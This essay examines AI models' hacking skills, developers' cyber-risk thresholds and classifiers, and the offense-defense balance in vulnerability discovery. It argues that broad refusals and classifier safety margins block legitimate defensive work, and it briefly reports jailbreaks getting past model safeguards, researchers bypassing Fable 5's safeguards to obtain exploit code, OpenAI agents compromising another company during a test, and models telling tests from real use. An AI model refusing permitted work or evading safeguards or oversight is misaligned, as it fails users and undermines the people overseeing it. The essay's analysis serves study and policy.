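# AI hacking skills in attack and defence, and the cost of restricting them too much

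## What does it mean to restrict an AI model for its hacking skills?

AI models that read and write computer code can also find security flaws in it, and the most capable models can write programs that exploit those flaws. Thieves and spies want this ability, but so do the people who repair software, because they have to find a flaw before they can fix it. A designation is a decision by a developer or government that a model's hacking skill is dangerous enough to require restrictions. It can lead to a delayed release, filters on the model's answers, or checks on who may use it.

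OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made such a designation on September 1, 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), its new model Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, with the right tools and without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model two days later but kept its most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also stop agencies and businesses from doing some legitimate work on their own defences.

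Developers also restrict models for their biological knowledge. A mistaken restriction there may slow a researcher down, while one in cybersecurity may leave a hospital's server open to attack. If mistaken restrictions do more harm in cybersecurity, developers should perhaps require stronger evidence of danger before restricting hacking skills than before restricting biological knowledge.

### The life of a flaw

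In an invented example, a small company sells a program that lets patients send documents to their clinic. For each uploaded picture, the program reads the picture's size from a number in the file, sets aside that much memory and copies the picture in. The programmer forgot to check that number against the picture's real size. Anyone who uploads a picture larger than its stated size can therefore make the program write past the space it set aside, over memory that controls what the computer does next. A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake like this one, in software or its configuration, that lets someone do what they should not be able to do.

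Attackers and defenders look for flaws in the same way. They read the code, or they feed the program thousands of malformed files and watch for a crash. The defender has extra work, because many suspected flaws are false alarms that somebody has to rule out before reporting to the company. The defender also has far more ground to cover, because the clinic has to secure every way into its systems, while an attacker needs only one working flaw. The US National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) describes this as the field's basic asymmetry.

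The next step is to build an exploit, the code or sequence of steps that uses the flaw to achieve an effect. In this example, the exploit is a picture file that gives its sender control of the clinic's server. An attacker builds it to copy patient records. A defender may build the same file and try it on a spare machine to prove that the flaw is real and worth fixing. A defender may also use it in a penetration test, an attack that the clinic has ordered on itself to learn how far an intruder would get. The flaw is called a zero-day as long as no patch exists.

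The defender and the attacker start to act differently at the reporting stage. The defender tells the software company privately and withholds the details until a fix is ready, while the attacker keeps the flaw secret or sells it to someone else who will keep it secret.

The company then writes a patch, a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. Here the patch is a line or two of code that compares the two sizes, and the company spends some days testing that ordinary uploads still work. Releasing the patch helps the clinics, but an attacker who compares the old version with the new one can see the added check and infer what was missing. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says a reason it blocks the automatic generation of exploits is that people can sometimes build an exploit from a security patch or a public report.

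A patch protects a system only once someone has installed it. One clinic installs it overnight. Another waits for a quiet weekend because its X-ray archive runs on the same server, and a third has no technician and never hears of it. The flaw is now an n-day, one whose patch exists but has not reached every machine, and attackers scan the internet for clinics still running the old version. The National Academies expect AI to speed up searching for targets and finding flaws more than checking alerts and installing patches, because those defensive tasks require teams to coordinate and avoid breaking things. Researchers describe this contest as the offense-defense balance, which compares how much attackers must spend to succeed with how much defenders must spend to stop them.

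### How a developer decides that a model is dangerous

Most large developers have written down what they will do if a model becomes capable of serious harm. These plans have much the same components, according to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several of the developers belong to. The developer names the risks it worries about, sets a capability threshold for each, tests its models against the thresholds, and adds safeguards when a model crosses one. All the Forum's members count advanced cyber threats among the key risks.

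According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 12 companies published or updated such a framework in 2025. Most of these commitments are voluntary, though California, New York and the European Union have built regulation on the frameworks, as noted in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary on Anthropic's framework by the research organisation GovAI.

To set a threshold, a developer first imagines specific attacks, including who the attacker is, which flaws they use and what each stage requires. The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to look for the bottlenecks, the stages at which an attacker would get stuck without help. A model's uplift is what it adds at those stages beyond what the attacker's existing tools and skills allow.

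OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds, High and Critical, and applies them to biology and cybersecurity side by side.

| Threshold | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| High | The model gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. | The model automates whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or automates finding and exploiting flaws that matter in real operations. |
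| Critical | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the full making of a biological threat through connected equipment without human help. | The model finds zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and writes working exploits for them without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a broad goal alone. |

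In either field, a model at the High level needs strong safeguards against misuse before release, and for a model at the Critical level the 2025 text required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. By August 2026 the company was preparing another version of the text, as eWeek reported in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

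OpenAI tracks a capability in this way only if the harm it could cause meets five conditions. The harm must have a plausible route, and tests must be able to measure the capability behind it. The harm must also be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must be new, meaning that nobody could cause it at the same scale or cost with the tools of, for example, 2021. Finally, it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI lists cybersecurity among its tracked categories, which means it judged that the worst cyberattacks meet all five conditions.

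OpenAI's account of its model Astra illustrates the procedure. On August 7, 2026, the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. Although it had not yet established that Astra had done so, it paused any internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security rules, as set out in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

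In further testing, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into exploits. That result was hard to interpret because the model might have seen the flaws during training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. All were in V8, the component of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Astra did much better on this test than OpenAI's previous model, and it also found and used two zero-days that were not part of the test. In assessments led by human experts, Astra built an attack that took over a computer when its browser opened a single file, and another that turned an ordinary user account on a well-protected operating system into one with full control. OpenAI set the threshold and reported the results itself, but lenient grading would not easily explain the discovery of two unknown flaws in a heavily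 studied browser.

OpenAI trained the model to turn down harmful requests and ran classifiers alongside it, which are smaller AI systems that inspect requests and answers and block those they judge dangerous. A refusal can come from either the model or a classifier. OpenAI also monitored the model's own actions, since a model can do damage even when no criminal is directing it. Weeks earlier, OpenAI's agents had compromised another company's systems during a hacking test. OpenAI warned users that this monitoring might interrupt long-running tasks and work with no evident connection to cybersecurity.

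### Mistakes about models, requests and people

A false positive is the mistake of treating a harmless model, request or user as dangerous, and a false negative is the mistake of treating a dangerous one as harmless. A developer setting up AI safeguards can be wrong about the model, the request or the user, and the consequences differ in each case.

Between August 7 and September 1, OpenAI held back Astra on a suspicion that its own tests later confirmed. If the tests had instead shown that Astra added little to older models, the suspicion would have been a false positive about a whole model, and every defender who could have used Astra in those weeks would have waited needlessly. A false negative at this level is a dangerous model that passes its tests and is released without safeguards. Bengio and colleagues warn that this could happen, since models have become better at telling a test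 from real use.

Safeguards can block legitimate work even when a model's designation is correct. Astra can be as dangerous as OpenAI believes, and its safeguards could still stop a technician who is repairing a server. The mistake would then be about that request alone. SC Media, a security trade publication, reported that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, users complained that its classifier flagged cybersecurity teaching material and ordinary programming conversations. Such complaints show that these refusals happen, but not how often.

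Some refusals of benign requests are deliberate. For its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories. It aims to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and to allow benign ones, such as fixing a known flaw. The other two categories fall in between. One is low-risk work that tends to be defensive, and the other is high-risk work that both attackers and professionals do, such as developing exploits. The classifier that screens requests cannot separate these categories exactly, so Anthropic adds what it calls a safety margin. It lets a request through only if it looks clearly safe, and accepts that some benign requests will be blocked. The margin is wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

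False positives are awkward to count because a classifier can work as intended and still block harmless requests. Anthropic has Fable 5 refuse all requests for exploits until the company has better means of telling who is asking, so a penetration tester with a signed contract is refused too. That refusal is correct under the policy, but it is a false positive when judged by what the tester was really doing. The second sense is the one that matters for assessing how much restrictions hinder defenders.

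False negatives at this level are harmful requests that the model answers, often because of a jailbreak, a prompt worded to get past the safeguards. In OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for its predecessor. The remaining 8.5% got past the model's training, so the other layers would have had to catch them.

The remaining kind of mistake is misjudging a person. Under verified access, such as Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), a developer checks someone's identity and purpose and then gives them more capability, or fewer refusals, than the public gets. Suppose two experienced penetration testers founded their own firm eight months ago. They have no accreditation yet and no public credit for finding a flaw. Anthropic's tier for offensive work requires a firm in that position to have been registered for at least a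 year, so they do not qualify, however honest they are. They can still use the public models and may apply again later. The opposite mistake, a false negative, would be to admit a criminal who used borrowed credentials. Developers can also wrongly flag people who never applied. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a stricter refusal boundary for users whom the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

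### The case for a higher bar in cybersecurity

The argument that mistaken restrictions cost more in cybersecurity than in biology rests on four premises. In their strongest form they run as follows.

1. The skills are symmetric. Finding a flaw, reasoning about an exploit and analysing unfamiliar code are the same tasks whoever performs them, so a developer cannot take them from attackers and leave them with defenders. Anthropic itself describes all security capabilities as dual use, and holds that for much professional work only the context, meaning who is doing it and with whose permission, separates the legitimate case from the harmful one.
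2. Defenders bear most of the cost of mistakes. A hospital's security team uses the product its employer bought, under its own name, and when the product refuses, the work stops. A criminal rewords the request, steals an account or switches to an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run outside its developer's control.
3. Harm is bounded and patchable. A cyberattack can be very expensive, but the victim restores the data, the software company closes the flaw, and the exploit stops working on every machine that installs the fix. Nobody can send out a patch for the human body. For the worst biological case, OpenAI itself reckons with millions of deaths and few available safeguards in society.
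4. Attackers already have strong tools. They have scanners, published exploits and other companies' models, so one more model gives them little uplift. Anthropic reasons this way about individual flaws: if many widely available models can find one, it considers it beneficial to let Fable 5 find and fix it too.

The premises depend on each other. If the skills were symmetric and a restriction took them equally from both sides, defenders would lose some help but face weaker attackers, and it would be hard to say which side benefited. The second and fourth premises make the effect unequal, because the restriction binds the people who obey it, while those who don't can use something nearly as good. The third premise limits the possible harm if a developer releases a dangerous model.

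According to this argument, restricting a model for its cyber capability should require stronger evidence of danger than restricting it for its biological capability. The claim is only comparative, so it still allows for restricting a model whose danger is well established.

AI companies now use nearly the same standard for biology and cybersecurity. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. When OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra in August 2026, again because it could not rule out the danger, it wrote that it was applying the same principle it had used for biology. Someone who accepts the four premises would keep that standard for biology, but for cybersecurity they would ask for evidence more like what OpenAI had by September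 1, when Astra had built working attacks on a browser and an operating system.

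## Which security tasks help attackers and defenders equally?

The first premise is that attackers and defenders need the same skills, but even where that is true, they may gain very different amounts from them. Reading server logs takes the same skill whoever does it, but a hospital has the logs of all its machines, while an intruder has only those they have reached. Log reading therefore has symmetry of skill (both sides use the same ability) but not symmetry of benefit (both sides gain equally). The case against restrictions depends mostly on who benefits more, because blocking a shared skill hurts defenders on balance only if they were gaining more from it than attackers.

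Security skills vary in how equally they help attackers and defenders. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) lists eight defensive abilities and an attack use for each. Some of the pairs are nearly identical. For example, a tool that finds flaws in a company's own systems will also find them in someone else's. Other pairs are less alike, such as writing patches and writing malware (malicious software), which have little in common beyond the ability to write code. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, points out that keeping a hidden foothold on a computer is a different job from finding and removing one, and concludes that researchers will probably have to judge AI's help to each side task by task. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, likewise hold that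 the same AI system can favour attackers in one use and defenders in another.

### Why the same skill pays differently

Attackers need only one way in, but once inside they still face several defences. According to Lohn, an intruder may have to communicate through the firewall, install software without alerting the antivirus program and send data out without setting off other alarms. A mistake at any stage can end the attack. Some flaws let attackers skip these steps. Heartbleed, a flaw in encryption software used by websites, let attackers read other users' private data directly from the server.

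Defenders have an advantage because they own the code and can find and fix its flaws before any outsider sees the program. Lohn notes that a defender can easily scan a gigabyte of software, but an intruder who scanned it on the victim's machine or sent it elsewhere would risk detection. Defenders have no such lead with open-source software, because attackers can also download and study it. The lead is shrinking for commercial programs too, as AI gets better at reverse engineering, which means figuring out how a program works from the finished version customers receive.

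Defenders can also record nearly everything that happens on their machines. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) predicts that this will eventually give defenders a decisive advantage, because an intruder cannot stay hidden forever and still achieve their goal. This assumes adequate investment, which a clinic with no technician has not made. Lohn also quotes Rob Joyce, a former head of the US National Security Agency's hacking team, who said that his people took the time to know a network better than those who designed and secured it.

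The two sides differ most in how well they can tolerate unreliable tools. An attacker whose tool fails nine times out of ten can usually run it again, although each failure may reveal something to the defender. A defender cannot install a patch that has a one-in-ten chance of breaking a hospital's X-ray archive. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights. Bengio and colleagues add that defenders in critical sectors find it hard to adopt AI tools because there are no standard methods for checking the tools' quality. If errors hold defenders back more than attackers, defenders should also benefit more as models become more reliable.

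*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) measured part of this handicap in live contests between AI agents. When defending agents got credit only if they kept their services running, their success rate did not differ significantly from the attacking agents' rate of breaking in. This is weak evidence that the sides were equal, since the test could have missed a real difference, but it is some evidence against the view that attackers always have the advantage.

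### Eight tasks compared

The table applies these differences to eight common tasks. The fourth column is a judgement, and the last column shows where Anthropic placed each task in its July 2026 rules for Claude Fable 5.

| Task | Defenders use it to | Attackers use it to | Who gains more | Anthropic's category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code analysis | review their own programs before release | look for weak points in a target's programs | Defenders; roughly even for open-source code | Benign, for secure coding and debugging |
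| Vulnerability discovery | find flaws and fix them | find a way in | Whoever finds the flaw first, if defenders can patch it | Low-risk dual use if other models can find the flaw, otherwise high-risk |
| Exploit development | prove that a flaw is real, test a patch, rehearse an attack | break in | Attackers | High-risk dual use |
| Malware analysis | learn what a malicious program does and how to spot it | study other criminals' tools | Defenders | Benign |
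| Patch writing | remove flaws | little, though the coding skill carries over to malware | Defenders | Benign, for simple or known flaws |
| Log analysis | notice intruders | check whether anyone has noticed them | Defenders | Benign |
| Evading detection | test whether their alarms work | stay hidden | Attackers | Prohibited |
| Ransomware | very little; a harmless imitation can test backups | lock up data and demand payment | Attackers | Prohibited |

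Defenders benefit most from tasks that involve material they already hold. Security teams collect more log data than they can read and throw much of it away, so a model that can read all of it may find connections that people would miss. Criminals learn nothing from an analysis of malware they wrote themselves. Skill at detection can still help attackers indirectly, because someone who knows what a detector looks for can design a program to evade it.

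Different defenders benefit from different tasks. According to *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on giving defenders better access to AI than attackers, software developers and security researchers benefit most from help with finding and preventing flaws, while a general IT administrator at a small organisation benefits more from help with running security tools. Restricting flaw-finding would therefore affect the small organisation mainly through its software suppliers.

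There is outside evidence on vulnerability discovery. In April 2026 Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave a group of large US firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared these firms with Chinese technology firms that could not use the model. The Glasswing firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% before the launch.

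However, the number of exploited flaws did not change. The share fell because the firms disclosed many more flaws that attackers were not using. The extra disclosures evidently did not help attackers, but Mosk's figures do not show that attacks became rarer. Attackers also had no access to the model, so the comparison cannot show which side would gain if both had it.

### Why defenders need exploits

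Defenders often need an exploit to do their work, even though they gain less from it than attackers do. They need it first to show that a suspected flaw is real. Willison (2026), in a blog post about Firefox, quotes the browser's maker, Mozilla, as writing that AI-generated reports used to look plausible but be wrong, and that they were easy to produce but slow and laborious to answer. SC Media reported that a surge of poor reports led cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, to stop paying for reported flaws in January 2026. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* credits the later improvement to software that lets the model write and run test cases. If no test can reproduce a suspected flaw, the software dismisses it.

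Defenders also use exploits to test patches. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes a three-run check in which the exploit must work on the original program, fail after the patch, and work again once someone removes the patch. The third run helps rule out that the exploit failed for an unrelated reason. An AI system wrote patches for 23 flaws, and all of them passed. Only 11 of those flaws were in independent outside software, and the system reported its own test results, so this result is poor evidence about patches in general.

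A patch can pass this check and still leave the flaw in place. In the invented clinic program, suppose the programmer adds the missing size check only to the page where patients upload pictures. The malicious picture no longer works on that page, but if the program also accepts pictures by email and copies them with the same faulty code, an attacker can email it instead. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) warns that a patch may pass every replay of an exploit while other paths still lead to the defect. *P2Patch* (2026) proposes looking for a new exploit that works against the patched program and using it to improve the patch. With this method, a defender needs the attacker's skill again after each attempted repair.

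Most of this work requires only a proof of concept, which is an input that triggers the flaw, such as a file that crashes the program. An attacker needs an exploit that takes control of the system. The Firefox work shows that an exploit can be much harder to produce than a proof of concept. Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 Firefox vulnerabilities in February 2026, by Anthropic's count, and Mozilla fixed most of the reported problems in its next version. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Anthropic then had the same model try to build practical exploits from the flaws. It succeeded in two cases, after several hundred attempts that cost about $4,000. Mozilla could repair its browser even though nearly all of the flaws had no full exploit, but penetration testers often need one.

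That gap gave defenders some protection, because attackers could not easily turn a list of flaws into working attacks. In March, InfoQ (2026) reported a prediction that the gap would not last long. By September, OpenAI's Astra was finding new flaws in Chrome and exploiting them. A proof of concept is more useful to an attacker who has a model that can turn it into a working attack.

AI developers can sometimes give customers the results of exploit work without giving them the ability to do it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes products that run the company's model in the background. A customer might receive a list of suggested patches but have no way to ask the model for an exploit. This suits a company that wants its software repaired, but it is less useful to a researcher who needs to explore a flaw by hand.

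### How Anthropic divides the tasks

Anthropic prohibits tasks that it says offer attackers far more than they offer defenders, because they have little direct defensive benefit, are openly criminal or contribute to very serious harm. Ransomware and sabotage of power or water systems are easy cases. Evading detection is a harder case, since Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly do it. Anthropic prohibits it anyway because the potential harm is high and real attackers use it often.

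High-risk tasks require almost exactly the same skills from attackers and defenders. Penetration testers imitate criminals, so they also break in, gain higher privileges and move from machine to machine. Fable 5 therefore blocks these tasks even for professionals. Low-risk tasks include scanning systems that anyone can reach over the internet. Anthropic expects to allow many of them, although its enlarged safety margin still blocks a large fraction.

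These boundaries have already moved, with no obvious change in who gains from malware analysis. In July Anthropic listed reverse engineering of malware as benign. By October it was warning ordinary users of its general models that its classifiers might interrupt malware analysis and exploit validation, though verified security staff could apply for access to both.

### The flaws that Anthropic holds back

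Anthropic allows most vulnerability discovery because it believes defenders gain more from knowing what to fix than attackers gain from the same reports. It makes an exception for what it calls high-uplift finding, which covers flaws that other widely available models cannot find. These tend to be very complex, and usually only top experts can identify them. A flaw that only Fable 5 could find might be very valuable to a criminal who got past the safeguards.

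But uplift works the same way for defenders. A company does not need Fable 5 to find a flaw it can already find with another model. The flaws Fable 5 withholds are the ones the company is least likely to find by other means.

How much harm this does depends on who else can find the flaws. If no other available model can find a flaw, most criminals probably can't either, and it may do no harm for years. State hacking teams are a bigger worry because they employ experts of the kind Anthropic has in mind. The protection also ends when another developer releases an equally capable model. Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a flaw in common logging software that became public in December 2021, to show how the baseline changes. A model that revealed the flaw before then would have helped attackers a great deal, but it would give them no advantage today because every scanner now detects it.

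Followed strictly, the rule lets ordinary users search for a difficult flaw only once attackers can find it with other models, so those users would not get the head start that the Glasswing firms had. Selected defenders do get early access to less restricted models, and everyone else depends on them to find and fix the flaw before attackers find it.

The rule is also hard to apply, because nobody knows in advance what kind of flaw a search will find. In June 2026 Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several flaws and write exploit code for one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit code. Under the rule Anthropic published days later, Fable 5 should have been allowed to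 find these flaws. Anthropic instead trained a new classifier that blocks the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases, and accepted that it would interrupt harmless coding work more often. The company was under unusual pressure because the US government had restricted the model over the Amazon report, so the episode may not show how it handles ordinary cases.

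## Does finding more flaws make software safer?

Anthropic allows most flaw-finding because it expects defenders to gain more from it than attackers do. Security researchers were debating whether defenders do gain more long before AI could find flaws. Repairing a flaw prevents an attack only if an attacker would otherwise have found it. If none would have, the patch only shows attackers how to break into machines that have not installed it.

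In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, the security researcher Eric Rescorla (2004; journal version 2005) argued that if a well-meaning researcher finds a flaw and keeps quiet about it, attackers can use it only if they find it themselves or somebody discloses it. He thought they would rarely find the same one, because programs seemed to contain a nearly endless supply. He studied 1,391 flaws recorded between 1997 and 2002 and analysed four operating systems separately. In none of the four did new discoveries slow significantly as people reported more flaws. Even his more optimistic estimate implied that half of all flaws would still be undiscovered after about two and a half years.

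Whether disclosure reduces harm depends heavily on how often attackers would have found the same flaws themselves. Suppose, for illustration, that attackers would have found 8 of every 100 flaws that researchers disclose. Disclosure then prevents secret use of those 8 flaws, but it exposes users who patch late to attacks with all 100. It reduces total harm only if attacks with a secret flaw do more than 12.5 times as much damage as attacks on late patchers with a disclosed one. If attackers would have found 20 of the 100, the threshold falls to five times. When a reader objected that researchers often find each other's bugs, Rescorla conceded that the rate of rediscovery was an open question.

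### How often do two people find the same flaw?

Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, tried to measure how often different people independently find the same flaw. When several people report a flaw to Microsoft before the patch is out, the company sometimes credits all of them. Of the 182 flaws with a credited reporter in Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004, at least 14 (7.7%) had two or three independent reporters. This is probably an undercount, because Microsoft usually released a patch in less than three months, which left little time for a second report, and it may not have credited every finder.

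Ozment also challenged the idea of an endless supply of flaws. He traced 39 flaws in OpenBSD 2.2, an operating system whose developers care unusually about security, and fitted statistical models to the dates people found them. The two best-fitting models gave estimates of about 4 and about 11 flaws still hidden. He warned that other models might fit without showing any decline. A later study with more data found that the supply shrank more slowly than he had estimated.

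Two larger studies followed in 2017 and disagreed. According to CyberScoop, *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) put the rediscovery rate at 15–20% a year, rising to almost 20% in the latest year. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, found less than 6% in a sample of about 200 zero-days. The security firm Flashpoint objected that RAND probably did not know when the second finder had discovered each flaw, which makes a rate hard to calculate. RAND suggested that people who build exploits for private use look for different flaws from people who hunt for flaws to share.

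If RAND was right about that, its lower figure is more relevant, because defenders need to know how often attackers find the same flaws, and most duplicate reports come from other well-meaning researchers. Those duplicates can even make a report less valuable, since the flaw would be patched without it. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) explains that a report's value depends on the chance that attackers would have exploited the flaw before another well-meaning person reported it.

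### What happens when both sides search harder?

These studies measured rediscovery at a given level of effort, but AI changes how much effort goes into finding flaws. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models what happens when attackers and defenders both get better at finding them. It treats everyone who wants a program patched as a single defender, and an attacker gains a zero-day by finding a flaw that this defender has missed.

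If a program has N flaws, and attackers find A of them while defenders find D, the expected number of zero-days is A × (N − D) / N. In a program with 10 flaws, attackers can expect 1.6 zero-days if each side finds 2 flaws, and 2.5 if each finds 5. The number falls to 0.9 if each finds 9, and to zero if each finds all 10. So when both sides improve equally, attackers benefit at first and defenders benefit later.

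Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to a wall along a border. A wall that covers half the border does little good, because invaders walk around it, but one twice as long stops them. The pattern holds only if the defender can eventually cover everything. Missile defence probably does not work this way, since every interceptor has some chance of missing. If both sides fire twice as many missiles, about twice as many get through.

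The calculation rests on three stated assumptions. The two sides' discoveries are unrelated, so attackers are no more likely to find a flaw that defenders have found than any other flaw. Nobody adds new flaws during the search. Each extra unit of effort yields the same number of flaws until none are left. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the pattern held when they relaxed each assumption in turn. But the model also treats a flaw as harmless once both sides have found it, which in effect assumes that defenders patch everything they find before anyone can use it.

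### An example with 100 flaws

The following example drops that last assumption and uses made-up numbers. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. Attackers and defenders each find any given flaw with probability *a*, which rises as their tools improve. Defenders fix a share *f* of their finds before attackers can use them.

Attackers find 100 × *a* flaws. The chance that defenders have also found each one and fixed it in time is *f* × *a*, so attackers are left with 100 × *a* × (1 − *f* × *a*) usable flaws.

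| Chance that each side finds a flaw (*a*) | All finds fixed in time (*f* = 1) | 90% fixed in time (*f* = 0.9) | Half fixed in time (*f* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.0 | 9.1 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 25.0 | 27.5 | 37.5 |
| 0.9 | 9.0 | 17.1 | 49.5 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 10.0 | 50.0 |

The speed of repair hardly matters when tools are weak, because defenders find few flaws to repair, but it matters a great deal when tools are strong. At *a* = 0.9, attackers have almost three times as many usable flaws when defenders fix half of their finds in time as when they fix 90%.

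The number of usable flaws peaks when *a* equals 1 / (2*f*). If defenders fix 90% in time, the peak comes at about 0.56, and past that point better tools on both sides help defenders. If they fix only half, the peak comes at 1, when both sides find every flaw. Equal progress therefore starts to help defenders only if *f* is greater than one half.

Even then, defenders may still be worse off than when they started. At *f* = 0.9, attackers have 9.1 usable flaws when both sides' tools are weak and 10 when both sides' tools are perfect. Perfect tools leave defenders who start from *a* = 0.1 better off only if they fix more than about 91% of their finds in time.

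By the same arithmetic, restricting AI equally for attackers and defenders can protect people or harm them, depending on how good the tools already are. Suppose both sides could find 90% of the flaws with an unrestricted model, and defenders fix 90% of their finds in time, leaving attackers with 17.1 usable flaws. A restriction that lowers both sides to 50% raises that number to 27.5. Lowering only the defenders to 50% raises it to 49.5, while lowering only the attackers to 50% cuts it to 9.5. But if the tools are weaker to begin with, and both sides find only 50% of the flaws, lowering both to 10% cuts the attackers' usable flaws from 27.5 to 9.1.

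### When programmers keep adding flaws

Real programs change every month, and people search them repeatedly. Suppose programmers add 20 new flaws to the example each year, and both sides search again every year with *a* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.9. Attackers have 17.1 usable flaws in the first year, as before. But defenders have removed 81 of the original 100, so the second year begins with only 39 flaws, and attackers have 6.7 they can use. After several years, the number of usable flaws settles at about 4.

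With weak tools, at *a* = 0.1, defenders remove only 9 flaws in the first year while programmers add 20. The backlog grows until attackers have about 20 usable flaws each year. Strong tools are much better for defenders over this longer period, although in the single search they left attackers with nearly twice as many usable flaws as weak tools did. With them, even if defenders fix only half of the flaws they find in time, the number attackers can use falls from 49.5 in the first year to about 22.

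So the one-half threshold applies to a single round of searching. Over many rounds, defenders can gain even if they repair flaws more slowly, provided that the flaws they fix too late for this year's attacks are gone before next year's. A clinic that never installs patches does not get this benefit, because attackers can still use its old flaws after the software company has fixed them.

The gain also disappears if programmers write flaws fast enough. In this example, if they added 100 a year instead of 20, attackers would again have about 20 usable flaws each year, even with the strong tools. Similarly, Garfinkel and Dafoe expect automated searching to favour defenders decisively if it finds a large majority of flaws and does so faster than programmers write new ones.

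### Do AI models find the same flaws?

The remaining assumption is that the flaws attackers find are unrelated to the ones defenders find. Ozment listed the use of similar tools as an obvious reason people would find the same flaws, and thousands of people now run a handful of AI models on the same code. Garfinkel and Dafoe foresaw in 2019 that automated tools might find the same flaws as each other more often than people do, and calculated that this would favour defenders.

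In the example, with *a* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.9, attackers can use 27.5 of the 50 flaws they find. This assumes the two sides' finds are unrelated, so defenders have also found half of those 50. If similar tools raise that overlap to three quarters, attackers can use about 16. If both sides find exactly the same flaws, attackers can use 5.

Some evidence of overlap comes from OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic. When OpenSSL (2026) announced patches for seven flaws on April 7, it listed more than one report for three of them: two for one flaw, four within five days for another, and six between February 13 and March 30 for the third. In June, OpenSSL again credited several finders for some flaws, including one reported on four dates between March and May.

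Three out of seven is a much higher share than Ozment's 7.7%, but seven flaws are very few, and OpenSSL attracts far more searchers than most software. The April announcement also leaves out who used AI. In *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months* (2026), Stanislav Fort of AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding flaws, wrote that in January the system found the flaw that had two reports, and that an Anthropic employee reported it 63 days later, probably with the help of Mythos. Fort warned against drawing sweeping conclusions from a single shared discovery.

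The maintainers of Linux, the operating system that runs many servers, see the same thing on a larger scale. Willy Tarreau, a longtime Linux developer, said in a statement reposted by Willison (2026) in April that the Linux security list used to receive two or three reports a week and was now receiving five to ten a day. He added that most of these reports were now correct, and that two people reported the same bug every day, which had never happened before. By May, the Linux documentation warned that several researchers tend to find the same flaws at once when they use AI, often on the same day, as Slashdot reported. Clemens Lang (2026), an engineer at the software company Red Hat, likewise described in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* how independent groups using language models reported the same flaw before it was public.

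More reports produce more duplicates even if everybody searches at random, so these accounts do not prove that AI models tend to find the same flaws. Laboratory tests help to separate the two explanations. *QuiLL* (2025) tested several language models on a set of known flaws and found that the ones they detected overlapped strongly. Nearly all the models detected some of the flaws, while none could explain certain others.

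*HoF-Bench* (2026), a later test, found that the overlap was far from complete. It gave ten cheap models code in which other AI systems had already found flaws, and counted how many of those flaws the models found. Running the same model four times turned up roughly 12 to 20 more flaws than running it once. Spreading the runs over different models turned up even more, which *HoF-Bench* attributes to the models missing only some of the same flaws.

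Models were less likely to rediscover harder flaws. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested three models on six flaws linked to Anthropic's Mythos, and told each model which file to search. GPT-5.5 found two, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none. Six flaws are too few for a reliable rate, and newer models may do better. But the result suggests that a weaker model will often miss what a stronger one has found, even when it searches the right file. If so, attackers without access to the best models would lag behind defenders on the hardest flaws, and the flaws both sides find would mainly be easier ones.

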